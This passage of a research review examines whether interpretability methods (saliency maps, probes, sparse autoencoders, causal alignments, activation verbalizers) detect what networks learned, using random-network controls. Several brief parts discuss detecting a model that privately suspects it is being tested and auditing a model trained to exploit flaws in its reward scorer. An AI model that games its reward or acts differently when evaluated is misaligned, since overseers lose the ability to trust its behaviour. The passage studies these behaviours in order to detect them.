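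Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, dispute this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the test to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Removing the ignored part of that direction reduces the effect of a swap by 80 percent, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject a correct explanation. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction between the three directions is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden state exchanges their roles.

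Wu and colleagues also point out that the swap in the MLP changed only 4.2 percent of the answers, which they regard as a failure to find anything. When they repeated the search, IIA was about 4 percent in the MLP and 70 percent in the residual stream, so IIA identified the right place. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. Several parts of a network often contribute to one answer, so a part that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own.

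The reply is convincing about the test but less so about the MLP. If the MLP normally carried the signal, swapping its whole state should weaken the right answer. The MLP could still carry two signals that cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in MLPs throughout a model.

They found a stronger version of the effect in GPT-2 XL, where a swap could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Here they had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only match an algorithm that returns the source's answer, and that the direction would probably fail on other facts. Wu and colleagues would train the direction on many examples and test it on new ones.

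### Competing circuits

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that compute logical functions, where they could list every candidate explanation. Many different circuits, which are parts of a network that supposedly perform a task on their own, reproduced a network's behaviour. Several algorithms could also be compatible with the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of its activation space.

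*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) introduces statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour depends on that circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. These tests are stricter than checking whether a circuit reproduces the right answers, but a different circuit in the same network might also pass them.

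## Verbal descriptions of activations that repeat the input

A verbalizer is a language model that takes activations from another model, the target, and describes them or answers questions about them in ordinary language. If the activations reveal which text the target was reading, the verbalizer can answer many questions from its own knowledge, without conveying anything the target has learned. An alignment map can similarly succeed on a random network by doing the network's task itself, but a verbalizer could do this more easily because it is a complete language model.

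### From activations to sentences

Patchscopes and SelfIE are similar methods that need no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target. Suppose the target's input ends in "New Zealand". The software records the activation at the last token in one layer. It then gives the verbalizer a prompt such as "The official currency of x" and replaces the activation at x with the recorded one. The verbalizer continues the prompt roughly as if x were "New Zealand".

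Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts one layer's activations for all the tokens into the verbalizer, and trains it to answer questions about them. The training examples come from conversations in which the assistant has instructions to behave in a certain way, such as talking like a pirate. The questions are about this behaviour, so the right answers are known. Like a probe, a LIT verbalizer is a trained explainer, but it starts with a language model's knowledge of the world.

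*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2026) defines privileged information as information that people can get by inspecting a model's internals but not by prompting the model. Its experiments test the simpler question of whether a verbalizer conveys anything that isn't available from the input. Suppose the target model is given the input "My name is Alice" and learned in training that this Alice comes from Peru. A verbalizer adds something to the input if it finds "Peru" in the activations, but not if it recovers only the name and guesses a likely country.

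### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues first used six fact-retrieval tasks from earlier evaluations of verbalizers. The questions asked for a country's currency, a dish's country of origin, an athlete's sport or position, the company behind a product, and the constellation a star belongs to. The target and the verbalizer were copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model, either Llama3 or Ministral. As a baseline, the same model received the original text and the question but no activations.

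On Llama3, this text-only baseline had an average accuracy of 0.64, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes had 0.38. On Ministral, the baseline scored 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. LIT beat the baseline on some tasks, such as naming an athlete's sport on Llama3 (0.84 against 0.76), but did worse on others. Patchscopes did badly even though its answer counted as right if the output for any layer of the verbalizer contained the right word. Its scores were also unstable. Running the same Llama3 experiment in a different order raised its average from 0.38 to 0.49.

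These results show that the benchmark can't detect privileged information, because a model without access to any activations does just as well as LIT. LIT must still have obtained the subject of each question from the activations, because it never saw the text. A verbalizer might convey privileged information on another task, which Li and colleagues explicitly don't rule out.

The next experiment tested whether a verbalizer could succeed just by recovering the text. A separate model, trained on 8.8 million web passages, rebuilt the text from the target's activations, and an ordinary Llama3 then answered the question using the rebuilt text. With the activations of all tokens, the rebuilt texts were almost perfect, and the answers averaged 0.64, the same as LIT. With only one activation, as in Patchscopes, the rebuilt texts had a similar structure to the originals but often missed key words.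 Answers based on them still matched or beat Patchscopes on about half of the tasks. The experiment shows that recovering the text is enough to do well, but not that LIT works this way internally.

### Whose knowledge the verbalizer reports

To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They wrote 500 biographies and interviews per person and trained the target, but not the verbalizer, on them. The target then read "My name is" followed by a name, and the verbalizer had to supply the facts about that person.

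In the first of three versions, the facts suited the names. Mohammad Aziz, for example, came from Pakistan and liked cricket. The second version shuffled the facts, so he came from France and liked skiing. In the third, both the names and the facts were made up, so Thexyx Wyryx came from Lumina and played Prismcourt. The table shows the accuracy for Llama3.

| Facts the target learned | Method | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Game |
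|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Text only | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Plausible | Patchscopes | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Plausible | LIT | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled | Text only | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled | Patchscopes | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Shuffled | LIT | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
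| Shuffled, but graded by the plausible facts | Patchscopes | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Shuffled, but graded by the plausible facts | LIT | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Fantasy | All three | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT names the right country for 72 percent of the plausible facts, but this is weak evidence that it reads the target's knowledge. When the target had learned shuffled facts, LIT named the country the target had learned only 3 percent of the time, and the country that suited the name 94 percent of the time. Patchscopes' apparently better results on shuffled sports and games are probably luck, since an ordinary Llama3 with no activations and the same number of attempts scored 0.19 on both.

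The verbalizers never answered correctly on the fantasy facts, although the target could recall 50 to 92 percent of them, depending on the category. The verbalizers may not be the only cause of this failure. A person's favourite drink isn't immediately useful to a target that has just read the person's name, so the activations may not contain that fact. The result with shuffled facts is also ambiguous. The target is itself a Llama model, so its activations may still link the name Mohammad Aziz to Pakistan, even after it has learned the shuffled facts.

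The last experiment avoids both problems. Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer on a larger fantasy world and gave it activations from an ordinary Llama3, which had not been trained on that world. A faithful verbalizer should have scored 0. LIT averaged 0.27 across the six categories, and Patchscopes 0.37. When the target had been trained on the fantasy facts, the averages were 0.24 and 0.35. The comparison isn't exact, because the second test used people who were not in the verbalizer's training data. There were also at most ten possible answers in each category, so some of the right answers must be lucky guesses. Still, the scores were no higher when the target had been trained on the facts, so they don't measure the target's knowledge.

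### Activation oracles

Newer verbalizers have faced stricter tests. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended LIT's approach to about a million training examples, including yes-or-no questions and predicting the words before or after an activation. They tested the resulting oracles on facts that they or other researchers had trained into a target model, and that did not appear in the model's input. The oracles learned only from activations of the model before it was trained on these facts, so they could not have memorized them.

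One test used 20 target models trained to play Taboo, each giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. In a version of the test with shuffled facts about invented people, accuracy on open models rose from about 5 percent for an untrained verbalizer to about 14 percent for the full oracle. That is low, but the targets' own knowledge was fragile, since they answered over 80 percent of open questions about these people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

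A blog post, *current activation oracles are hard to use*, reports less encouraging results for the oracles released with that paper. In one experiment, the target, Qwen3-32B, worked on problems that were either complete or missing a necessary number. The researchers picked out neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared with both kinds of problem. Given the activations for the same phrase from each kind, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. The oracle's explanations look insensitive to the target's state, although the activations at those phrases may not have recorded that anything was missing.

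The researchers also asked the oracle why the target was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10 percent of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, but only about 5 percent remained after the researchers removed answers that a language model could give from the preceding text. When they edited the earlier reasoning so that the target changed course for a different reason, every correct new answer repeated a keyword from just before the chosen spot.

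They also ran the oracle without activations. When asked about topics that Chinese models censor, it sometimes revealed more than it did with activations, so its answers can come from its own training. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends this control for all future evaluations. However, in one demanding test, the researchers pushed the target's activations slightly towards the concept of pirates, and the oracle detected the change before a language model could detect it in the target's output.

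### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no questions or known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a verbalizer to turn an activation h into a text z, and a second model, the reconstructor R, to turn the text back into an activation. Training minimizes the average error

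‖h − R(z)‖²

The verbalizer is not given a question, so it gets no hint about which answer the researcher expects. This is an advantage over LIT, whose answers sometimes follow false suggestions in the question. When Li and colleagues asked LIT about a New Zealand coin and added that the currency must be the shekel, its answer agreed.

But an NLA can also achieve a low error by quoting the input. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's lower layers, so it can recompute much of the activation from the original words. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that a reconstructor given the last 12 tokens of the input instead of a description explained 64 percent of the variance in the activations. One of their NLAs, which tended to quote the input at length, explained about 80 percent. A high reconstruction score is therefore weak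 evidence that a description contains anything beyond the input text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some quoting in their NLAs, but it did not dominate. They acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all five of their main accuracy tests, so they use these tests only to compare NLAs with one another. Their interventions provide better evidence. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a state in Claude Opus 4.6, converted the edited text back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then more often gave the odd numbers that a user had asked for, instead of the even numbers that its instructions rewarded. A random change of the same kind had less effect. The descriptions therefore capture something that affects behaviour, although the input also stated the reward rule.

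The best-known application of these descriptions is detecting when a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so. The descriptions mentioned testing more often on evaluations than on ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the descriptions would differ in the same way if the activations only recorded the artificial style of the prompts. Because that style is part of the input, these comparisons can't show that the model believes it is being tested.

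Taboo models allow a cleaner test. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one verbalizer to three models that shared a base model but had different secret words. All three read the same text, but the verbalizer gave a different answer for each, which it could not have done by repeating the input. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a Taboo model, which should remove most of what the two have in common. Descriptions of the difference revealed the secret word for most of the models.

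An audit by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is harder to interpret. The audited model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. An AI agent with an NLA could discover this without seeing the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had received the same training. It may have described the behavior from its own weights, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues. Such a description is still useful to an auditor who wants to know what the model has learned, but it doesn't show that the information was in the activations.

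Bazzani and Mossing also report a positive result. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, it did better from NLA descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. This is privileged information by the strict definition, because prompting the model didn't bring it out. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so the information was in the input.

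It is less clear whether verbalizers help explain behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into a model. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) collected unexpected behaviours from ordinary use and tested their causes by editing the prompts. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 when the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Another AI model then predicted whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs did not improve its predictions over reading the transcript alone, for either of the two main target models or any of the three predictor models.

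Some of these effects may be impossible to predict without running the experiment, so the result doesn't prove that the activations lack the relevant information. But it is consistent with the successes on Taboo, where the secret word stands out in a description because it appears nowhere in the text. The names "max" and "min" are already in the prompt, so a useful description would have to identify them as the cause of the error. The NLA outputs stated such a causal link for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed a behaviour.

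## What the cases share and where they differ

The seven cases differ in what researchers took away, what survived, and which of the three failures resulted.

| Case | Randomized or removed | What hardly changed | Failure | What did change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | The network's weights | Guided backpropagation maps | Insensitive explanation | Gradient and GradCAM maps |
| Attention weights | The attention weights, with the rest of the model fixed | The prediction, for many texts | Non-unique explanation | Positive predictions in the Diabetes task |
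| Probes | The network's weights, often without its word vectors | Accuracy on tense and parts of speech | Insensitive score | Accuracy with few training examples; code length |
| SAEs on random transformers | The transformer's weights | Average auto-interpretability score | Insensitive score | How many different tokens a latent responds to |
| SAEs with random parts | The SAE's encoder or its directions, wholly or partly | Some scores, for some baselines | Insensitive score, in part | Explained variance |
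| Causal alignments | The language model's weights | IIA with non-linear maps | Insensitive score and non-unique explanation | IIA with linear maps; IIA on unfamiliar names |
| Verbalizers | Access to the activations | Accuracy on fact-retrieval questions | Insensitive score, and insensitive explanations when the facts were shuffled | The secret words named for different Taboo models |

Guided backpropagation is the clearest case of an explanation that doesn't depend on the model. In most of the other cases, a score stayed the same while the explanations behind it could be quite different. Wherever researchers compared a trained network with a random one, some other measurement distinguished the two, so none of these results shows that training leaves nothing for a method to detect.

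### Other sources of a good result

An explanation method can give a good result without using what the network learned. The result can come instead from structure in the input, the network's architecture, the explainer's own capacity or knowledge, or selection from many candidates. Several of these usually contribute at once, in proportions that differ from case to case.

Saliency maps, probes and SAEs on random transformers all mostly reflect the input. Guided backpropagation largely reproduces the image, many probes learn which label goes with each word, and the SAE latents of random transformers mostly respond to single tokens. The noise control in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* supports this for SAEs, since a high score required consistent input but not trained weights.

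The architecture determines how much of its input a random network passes on. Small filters let guided backpropagation recover an image, and skip connections carry token vectors into the late layers of a random transformer. Random networks can also do more than pass on their input. Adebayo and colleagues cite work in which an initially untrained image network could remove noise or fill in missing parts after being fitted only to a single image. *Automated Interpretability Metrics* cites a similar finding that transformers can learn some algorithmic tasks when only their token embeddings are trained and all other weights stay random. These networks did receive a little training, so they aren't null models, but they show that the arrangement of layers can be useful apart from what the weights have learned.

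Architecture also matters most for attention, where Jain and Wallace suspect that the cause is an encoder that mixes information from different words. But nobody randomized the rest of the model in these experiments. The other trained weights preserved the prediction, so the experiments don't show what a random network can produce.

In the remaining three cases, the explanation depends mostly on the explainer. A powerful alignment map can solve the task on its own. An SAE with frozen directions still has a trained encoder, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* suggests, but does not confirm, that this encoder mainly learns which random directions to combine for each input.

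Verbalizers have a language model's knowledge of the world, but to answer a question they must also be able to extract what it is about from the activations. Li and colleagues trained a verbalizer based on Ministral to read the activations of Llama3. It averaged 0.08 on the six fact-retrieval tasks, compared with 0.64 for a Llama3 verbalizer, although Ministral could answer most of the questions from the text alone.

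### How much selection can contribute

An SAE has tens of thousands of latents, so a researcher who searches for the one that best matches a concept will find an apparent match even if no latent is related to it. We can estimate how good such a chance match will look.

Suppose m independent latents are all unrelated to the concept, and we measure each one's correlation with it over N examples. Each correlation is roughly normal around 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√N. The chance that a normal variable lies more than z standard deviations above its mean falls roughly as exp(−z²/2), so about m · exp(−z²/2) of the latents will exceed z. Setting this number to 1 gives z = √(2 ln m), and the largest correlation is about

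r_max ≈ √(2 ln(m) / N)

The SAEs for Gemma in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* had 73,728 latents, 32 for each of the 2,304 entries of an activation. With that many, the formula gives 0.47 for 100 examples and 0.15 for 1,000. (It runs slightly high at these sizes. A closer calculation gives about 0.42 and 0.14.)

Suppose the concept is present in half of the examples and the latent is active in half of them. A correlation of r then means the two agree on a fraction (1 + r)/2 of the examples. The best unrelated latent would therefore seem to detect the concept with 74 percent accuracy over 100 examples and 57 percent over 1,000.

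Overlap among real latents lowers the maximum, but only slowly, because the maximum depends on the logarithm of m. With 1,000 independent latents instead of 73,728, the formula still gives 0.37 for 100 examples. Collecting more examples lowers the maximum much more than shrinking the dictionary does.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* argues that a large dictionary can inflate probing scores, because some of its latents will match any concept by chance. The calculation fully supports this only if researchers choose and test a latent on the same examples. A correlation caused by sampling noise disappears on new examples, and accuracy falls back to 50 percent. Researchers normally test probes on new examples, so this kind of luck can't explain much of a good final score.

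A random direction's lucky score can carry over to new examples if the direction happens to point partly along one that really separates texts with the concept from texts without it. The formula still applies, with N replaced by the number of dimensions, because the cosine similarity of two random directions behaves like a correlation over that many examples. In 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions has a similarity of about 0.10 to any given direction.

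That is a weak match, but the estimate assumes that activations vary equally in all dimensions. If nearly all the variation lay in 100 of them, the best match would be about 0.47 again. Selection of this kind may help explain why one latent from a random encoder reached a probing accuracy of 0.64, though the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed.

Selection also affects which latents readers see. The examples of meaningful latents from SAEs with random parts were among those with the highest scores. In another comparison, which used SAEs on CLIP, a model that relates images to text, the researchers chose latents by how rarely they were active. In layers 3 and 9, some latents of the trained SAEs responded to clearer concepts than those of random SAEs, but in layers 5 and 7 many remained ambiguous.

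### Four ways to go wrong

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes one framework for all these failures. It treats an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the network, which should give the right answers to a chosen set of questions. One such question is what the output would be if a certain unit were 0. The average error of an explanation e is

L(e) = E_q[ D(true answer to q, answer predicted by e) ]

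where E_q is the average over the questions q, and D measures how far apart the two answers are. Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case. The questions are swaps, D is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't, and IIA is 1 − L.

Within this framework, an analysis can go wrong in four ways:

- estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or the researcher skipped a correction for multiple comparisons
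- misspecification: even the best explanation of the allowed kind fits the network badly
- non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit the network equally well
- mismatch: the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another

The salmon's "active" voxels are an estimation error, and so is a latent that matches a concept only in the examples used to select it. A linear alignment map is misspecified if the network stores the variable non-linearly. The paper's example of a mismatch is a researcher who reports a probe's high accuracy as evidence that the network computes a concept.

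Standard statistical practice deals with estimation error, and comparisons with random networks deal with much of the mismatch. Better estimates don't remove non-identifiability, which has two causes, underspecification and overdetermination.

Underspecification means the evidence is too weak to distinguish among the allowed explanations. In Conneau and colleagues' tense task, for instance, the main verb nearly always had the same tense as most of the other verbs. A probe that reads the main verb and a probe that picks the most common tense among all the verbs would agree on nearly every sentence, although they use different information.

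Overdetermination is a property of the network, which has several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the same behaviour. An explanation that mentions only one of them can therefore still reproduce the output. The paper cites a finding called the hydra effect, in which disabling a seemingly important component can leave a language model's behaviour unchanged because other components compensate.

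In the paper's minimal example of overdetermination, A and B both copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1. The table compares the real system with three explanations. Each explanation keeps some parts and fixes the others at 0, so forcing a part it leaves out has no effect on its prediction.

| Experiment | Real output | "Only A" | "Only B" | "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | X | X | X |
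| Force A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| Force A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| Force B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| Force B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

If the five experiments count equally, "only A" and "only B" each have an average error of 0.2, no matter how often X is 1, and "A and B" has an error of 0. Forcing A to 1 is the same as swapping in its value from a run with X = 1, so interchange interventions can distinguish these explanations, while checking only whether each circuit reproduces the normal output can't.

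Adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations, so richer interventions are the main remedy for overdetermination. The main remedy for underspecification is to allow fewer kinds of explanation.

### Whether non-identifiability is the common root

*The Dead Salmons* concludes that the failures share a "common root cause" in non-identifiability, which means that many explanations fit one network. Insensitivity is a different problem, in which many networks get the same explanation or score. Either can occur without the other, so the paper's conclusion has to be checked against each case.

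It fits attention well. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that their adversarial weights may have uncovered other plausible explanations of the same prediction, each sufficient but incomplete. In that case, they would want a model to highlight all of them. The same is true of A and B, where a heat map that highlights only A leaves out half of the mechanism.

Causal alignments also fit this pattern. Sutter and colleagues matched two different algorithms almost perfectly to networks trained to use one of them. *The Dead Salmons* associates causal methods mainly with overdetermination, but underspecification describes this result better. The false match succeeded because the alignment maps were so flexible, and it didn't require the networks to have redundant mechanisms. Linear maps, which are less flexible, identified the right algorithm.

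The theory also predicts that a false explanation is more likely to fit when the set of allowed explanations is larger. More powerful alignment maps did reach higher IIA on random networks, and MLP probes memorized random labels much better than linear probes. The evidence from SAEs is weaker. In the smallest Pythia models, descriptions scored somewhat lower for random networks than for trained ones, and the gap narrowed in larger models, which had larger dictionaries but also differed in other ways.

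Guided backpropagation does not fit this pattern because it is a fixed formula that returns exactly one map for a given network, image and label, so there is no set of explanations to enlarge and no tie to break. In the framework's terms, its failure is a mismatch, because the map mainly measures a property of the image but people interpret it as a description of the network.

*The Dead Salmons* argues for including saliency maps on the grounds that researchers have altered images so that the saliency map changed almost arbitrarily while the network's output stayed the same. The paper counts the two maps as very different explanations that fit equally well. This shows that some maps aren't determined by the behaviour they are supposed to explain. But both maps come from the same network, so this is a different problem from that of guided backpropagation, which produces maps that are too similar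 across different networks.

Probes and verbalizers are also better described as mismatches. A probe's accuracy and a verbalizer's score on a set of questions are both well defined, but it is a mistake to treat them as measures of what the network learned. A verbalizer's right answer could come from information stored in the target or in the verbalizer itself. Counting this ambiguity as non-identifiability would extend the term to every test that fails to separate two hypotheses, and would make the claim about a common root true almost by definition. The paper attributes the result of its randomized BERT experiment to a combination of estimation error and mismatch.

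SAEs are a mixed case. They often find different features in the same activations when trained from different random starts or with different dictionary sizes. Dhor and Chen (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Structure* that this results from the training objective, which involves only the activations at one layer, not the layers that produce or use them.

As an alternative, Dhor and Chen treat an activation's passage through the layers as a process in time and approximate it with a linear one. The eigenvalues of this approximation describe how its components grow, shrink or oscillate from one layer to the next. They prove that, under their assumptions, the eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of coordinates, and that the error in estimating them from M samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. One of the three language models they tested showed the predicted rate.

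The result is identifiable but hard to read. On the indirect object task, the components for these eigenvalues were worse than ordinary principal components at predicting the effects of disabling parts of the model. Dhor and Chen conclude that the identifiable object and the legible object are different. A random transformer would also have eigenvalues, so even a unique answer need not reflect anything the network learned.

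A unique dictionary also would not help the auto-interpretability score distinguish trained transformers from random ones. Even if every SAE trained on a random transformer found the same latent for "vegetables", that latent's description would still score highly.

The results on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* are harder to classify. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered almost none of them and TopK recovered 99.9 percent. Both received the same kind of data, so the data contained enough information to find the features. The paper attributes TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. If so, the problem was underspecification, and narrowing the set of possible explanations solved it. But the other designs may have failed to find their best solution, which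 would be an estimation error. TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to Gemma, where TopK SAEs with random parts again came close to fully trained ones.

### The case for separate errors

There is considerable support for the rival view that these are unrelated mistakes, each of which a better method will fix. Unlike guided backpropagation, the plain gradient doesn't reproduce the image. A probe's code length separates trained networks from random ones better than its accuracy does, and entropy shows a difference between latents that is missing from their average score. None of these fixes would help with the other problems; measuring a probe's code length, for example, wouldn't improve a saliency map.

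*The Dead Salmons* replies that many of the repairs are standard statistical remedies that researchers have introduced one case at a time. Examples include limiting the capacity of a probe, testing an SAE on separate data and adding a random baseline. Recognizing these as standard remedies would make it easier to apply them consistently and to see which problems they leave untouched. This is a fair description of the work on probes and SAEs, but it is less convincing for guided backpropagation, where Nie and colleagues found the cause by analysing the formula and the remedy is to use a different one.

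Newer methods also give some reason for doubt, because they have brought back old problems. Alignment maps can compute the answer themselves, as powerful probes can. SAE descriptions can score well by identifying single words, as many probes did, and verbalizers have both problems.

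## Incentives in publishing and benchmarks

Newer explanation methods have repeated mistakes already documented in older ones. One possible reason is that researchers gain more from proposing a method than from checking whether it works just as well on a random network. Publication dates, surveys of papers and studies of benchmarks provide some evidence on this, though none measures researchers' motives.

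### How long the tests took

The table shows roughly when researchers began using each method to explain networks and when the first prominent test exposed a problem. Most of these tests used a random network or a partly random explainer. The attention test altered the weights, and the verbalizer test removed the activations. The last column lists earlier controls and warnings, with a dash where none became well known. One of these, a 2016 paper by Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi, had already shown that some saliency methods barely distinguish one neuron from another, as Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge.

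| Method | In use from | First prominent test | Delay in years | Earlier control or warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps | 2014–2015 | 2018, Adebayo and colleagues | 3–4 | 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi |
| Attention weights | 2015 | 2019, Jain and Wallace | 4 | – |
| Probes | 2016 | 2018, Conneau and colleagues | 2 | – |
| SAEs on random transformers | 2023 | 2025, Heap and colleagues | 2 | 2023, Bricken and colleagues; not taken up as routine |
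| SAEs with random parts | 2023 | 2026, Korznikov and colleagues | 3 | 2023, Cunningham and colleagues (random directions); not taken up as routine |
| Causal alignments | 2023 | 2025, Sutter and colleagues | 2 | 2023, Makelov and colleagues (random MLP weights); not taken up as routine |
| Verbalizers | 2024 | 2026, Li and colleagues | 2 | – |

The delays were somewhat longer for saliency maps and attention than for later methods, but seven cases are too few to establish a trend. The start dates are also debatable. The table includes only methods whose problems were eventually found, so it omits any method that nobody has tested, however long it has been in use.

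In three cases, a relevant control appeared in the same year as the method. Two of these controls seemed to favour the method, which may be why they caused little concern. Bricken and colleagues put their less favourable automated scores in an appendix, and automated scoring later became a standard way to evaluate SAEs. Even Heap and colleagues write that auto-interpretability scores in the 2023 study "discriminated effectively" between trained and random transformers. This is true of the scores people assigned by hand, but not of the median automated score.

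### What explanation papers test

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers supported their method only with examples. Another 58 percent included a quantitative test, and 22 percent included a user study. The share of papers relying on examples alone fell slowly over the period, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20 percent.

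The review by Nauta and colleagues also provides the most direct count of random-model controls. Among 361 papers that introduced, applied or evaluated explanation methods, it lists only five that randomized the model and checked whether the explanation changed, and about 60 that compared explanations with what people already knew about the subject. Some of this gap exists because Adebayo and colleagues published the randomization test only in 2018, and because the test doesn't suit every kind of explanation. Still, comparing explanations with prior knowledge measures plausibility, and an explanation that ignores the model can pass that test.

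*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) includes a newer survey of 617 papers from two editions each of three leading machine learning conferences, held between 2023 and 2025. A language model answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. According to its answers, 77 percent of the papers mainly proposed a new method, 56 percent claimed to test faithfulness, and 11 percent claimed to include a user study. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88 percent of them. The survey recorded what papers claimed, so a weak test of faithfulness counted as much as a strong one. None of the questions covered random models, so the survey has no figure to compare with the five papers in the older review.

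Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, report a much lower figure for user studies. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database and kept the 253 whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation". Of these, 128 had tested explanations with people, which is 0.7 percent of the original 18,254. This filter would have missed any paper that described its user study only in the main text. The other two surveys looked at narrower sets of papers and found 22 and 11 percent, so 0.7 percent is probably too low for papers that introduce methods at leading conferences.

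The studies also varied in quality. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't say how many people took part, and Suh and colleagues note that many simply asked participants whether they found the explanation explainable. More studies of this kind would not expose an insensitive explanation, since people in the experiment by Chu and colleagues rated random saliency maps almost as highly as real ones.

There is less evidence about research on the internal workings of language models. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten well-known papers that make or imply causal claims about a network's internals. None had a section setting out the assumptions its claim depended on, and none included what Lin and Liu counted as a full falsifiability test. Five treated a good score as support for a causal claim, and three partly did. The other two kept the score and the claim separate, and both were critiques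 of existing methods.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts can't be generalized to the field. They report similar results for 30 more papers, but the two people who coded these saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Their coding can show what a paper states in its title and abstract, but not whether it discusses its assumptions later.

*Modelpedia* (2026), a catalogue of findings about AI models, reports that most such findings from one 2025 conference rest on a single dataset and a single model. These findings may still be true, but it is hard to tell whether a result is specific to one model without testing another.

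Users of explanation methods don't necessarily demand more. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people, mostly academics, who had worked with such methods. When asked why they had chosen a particular method, 18 mentioned ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 popularity, and 10 support from rigorous research. Eight said they had either not evaluated whether the explanations were faithful or assumed that they were. Yet 15 said the method had helped significantly. The respondents may have been unusually enthusiastic, and people can find an explanation helpful without knowing whether it is right.

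### Benchmarks that gave high scores to the wrong thing

A benchmark can do harm if researchers use it to choose between methods and it measures the wrong property. For saliency maps, one popular test was object localization. A person draws a box around the object in a photograph, and a program measures how well the highlighted region matches the box, for example with

overlap score = area in both regions / area in either region

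The score is useful when the goal is to find objects, but it measures faithfulness only if the network relies on the object. Suppose a network recognizes boats by the water around them. A faithful map highlights the water and scores close to 0, while an edge detector that mostly outlines the boat scores much higher. A developer who picked the method with the higher score would miss the network's reliance on water.

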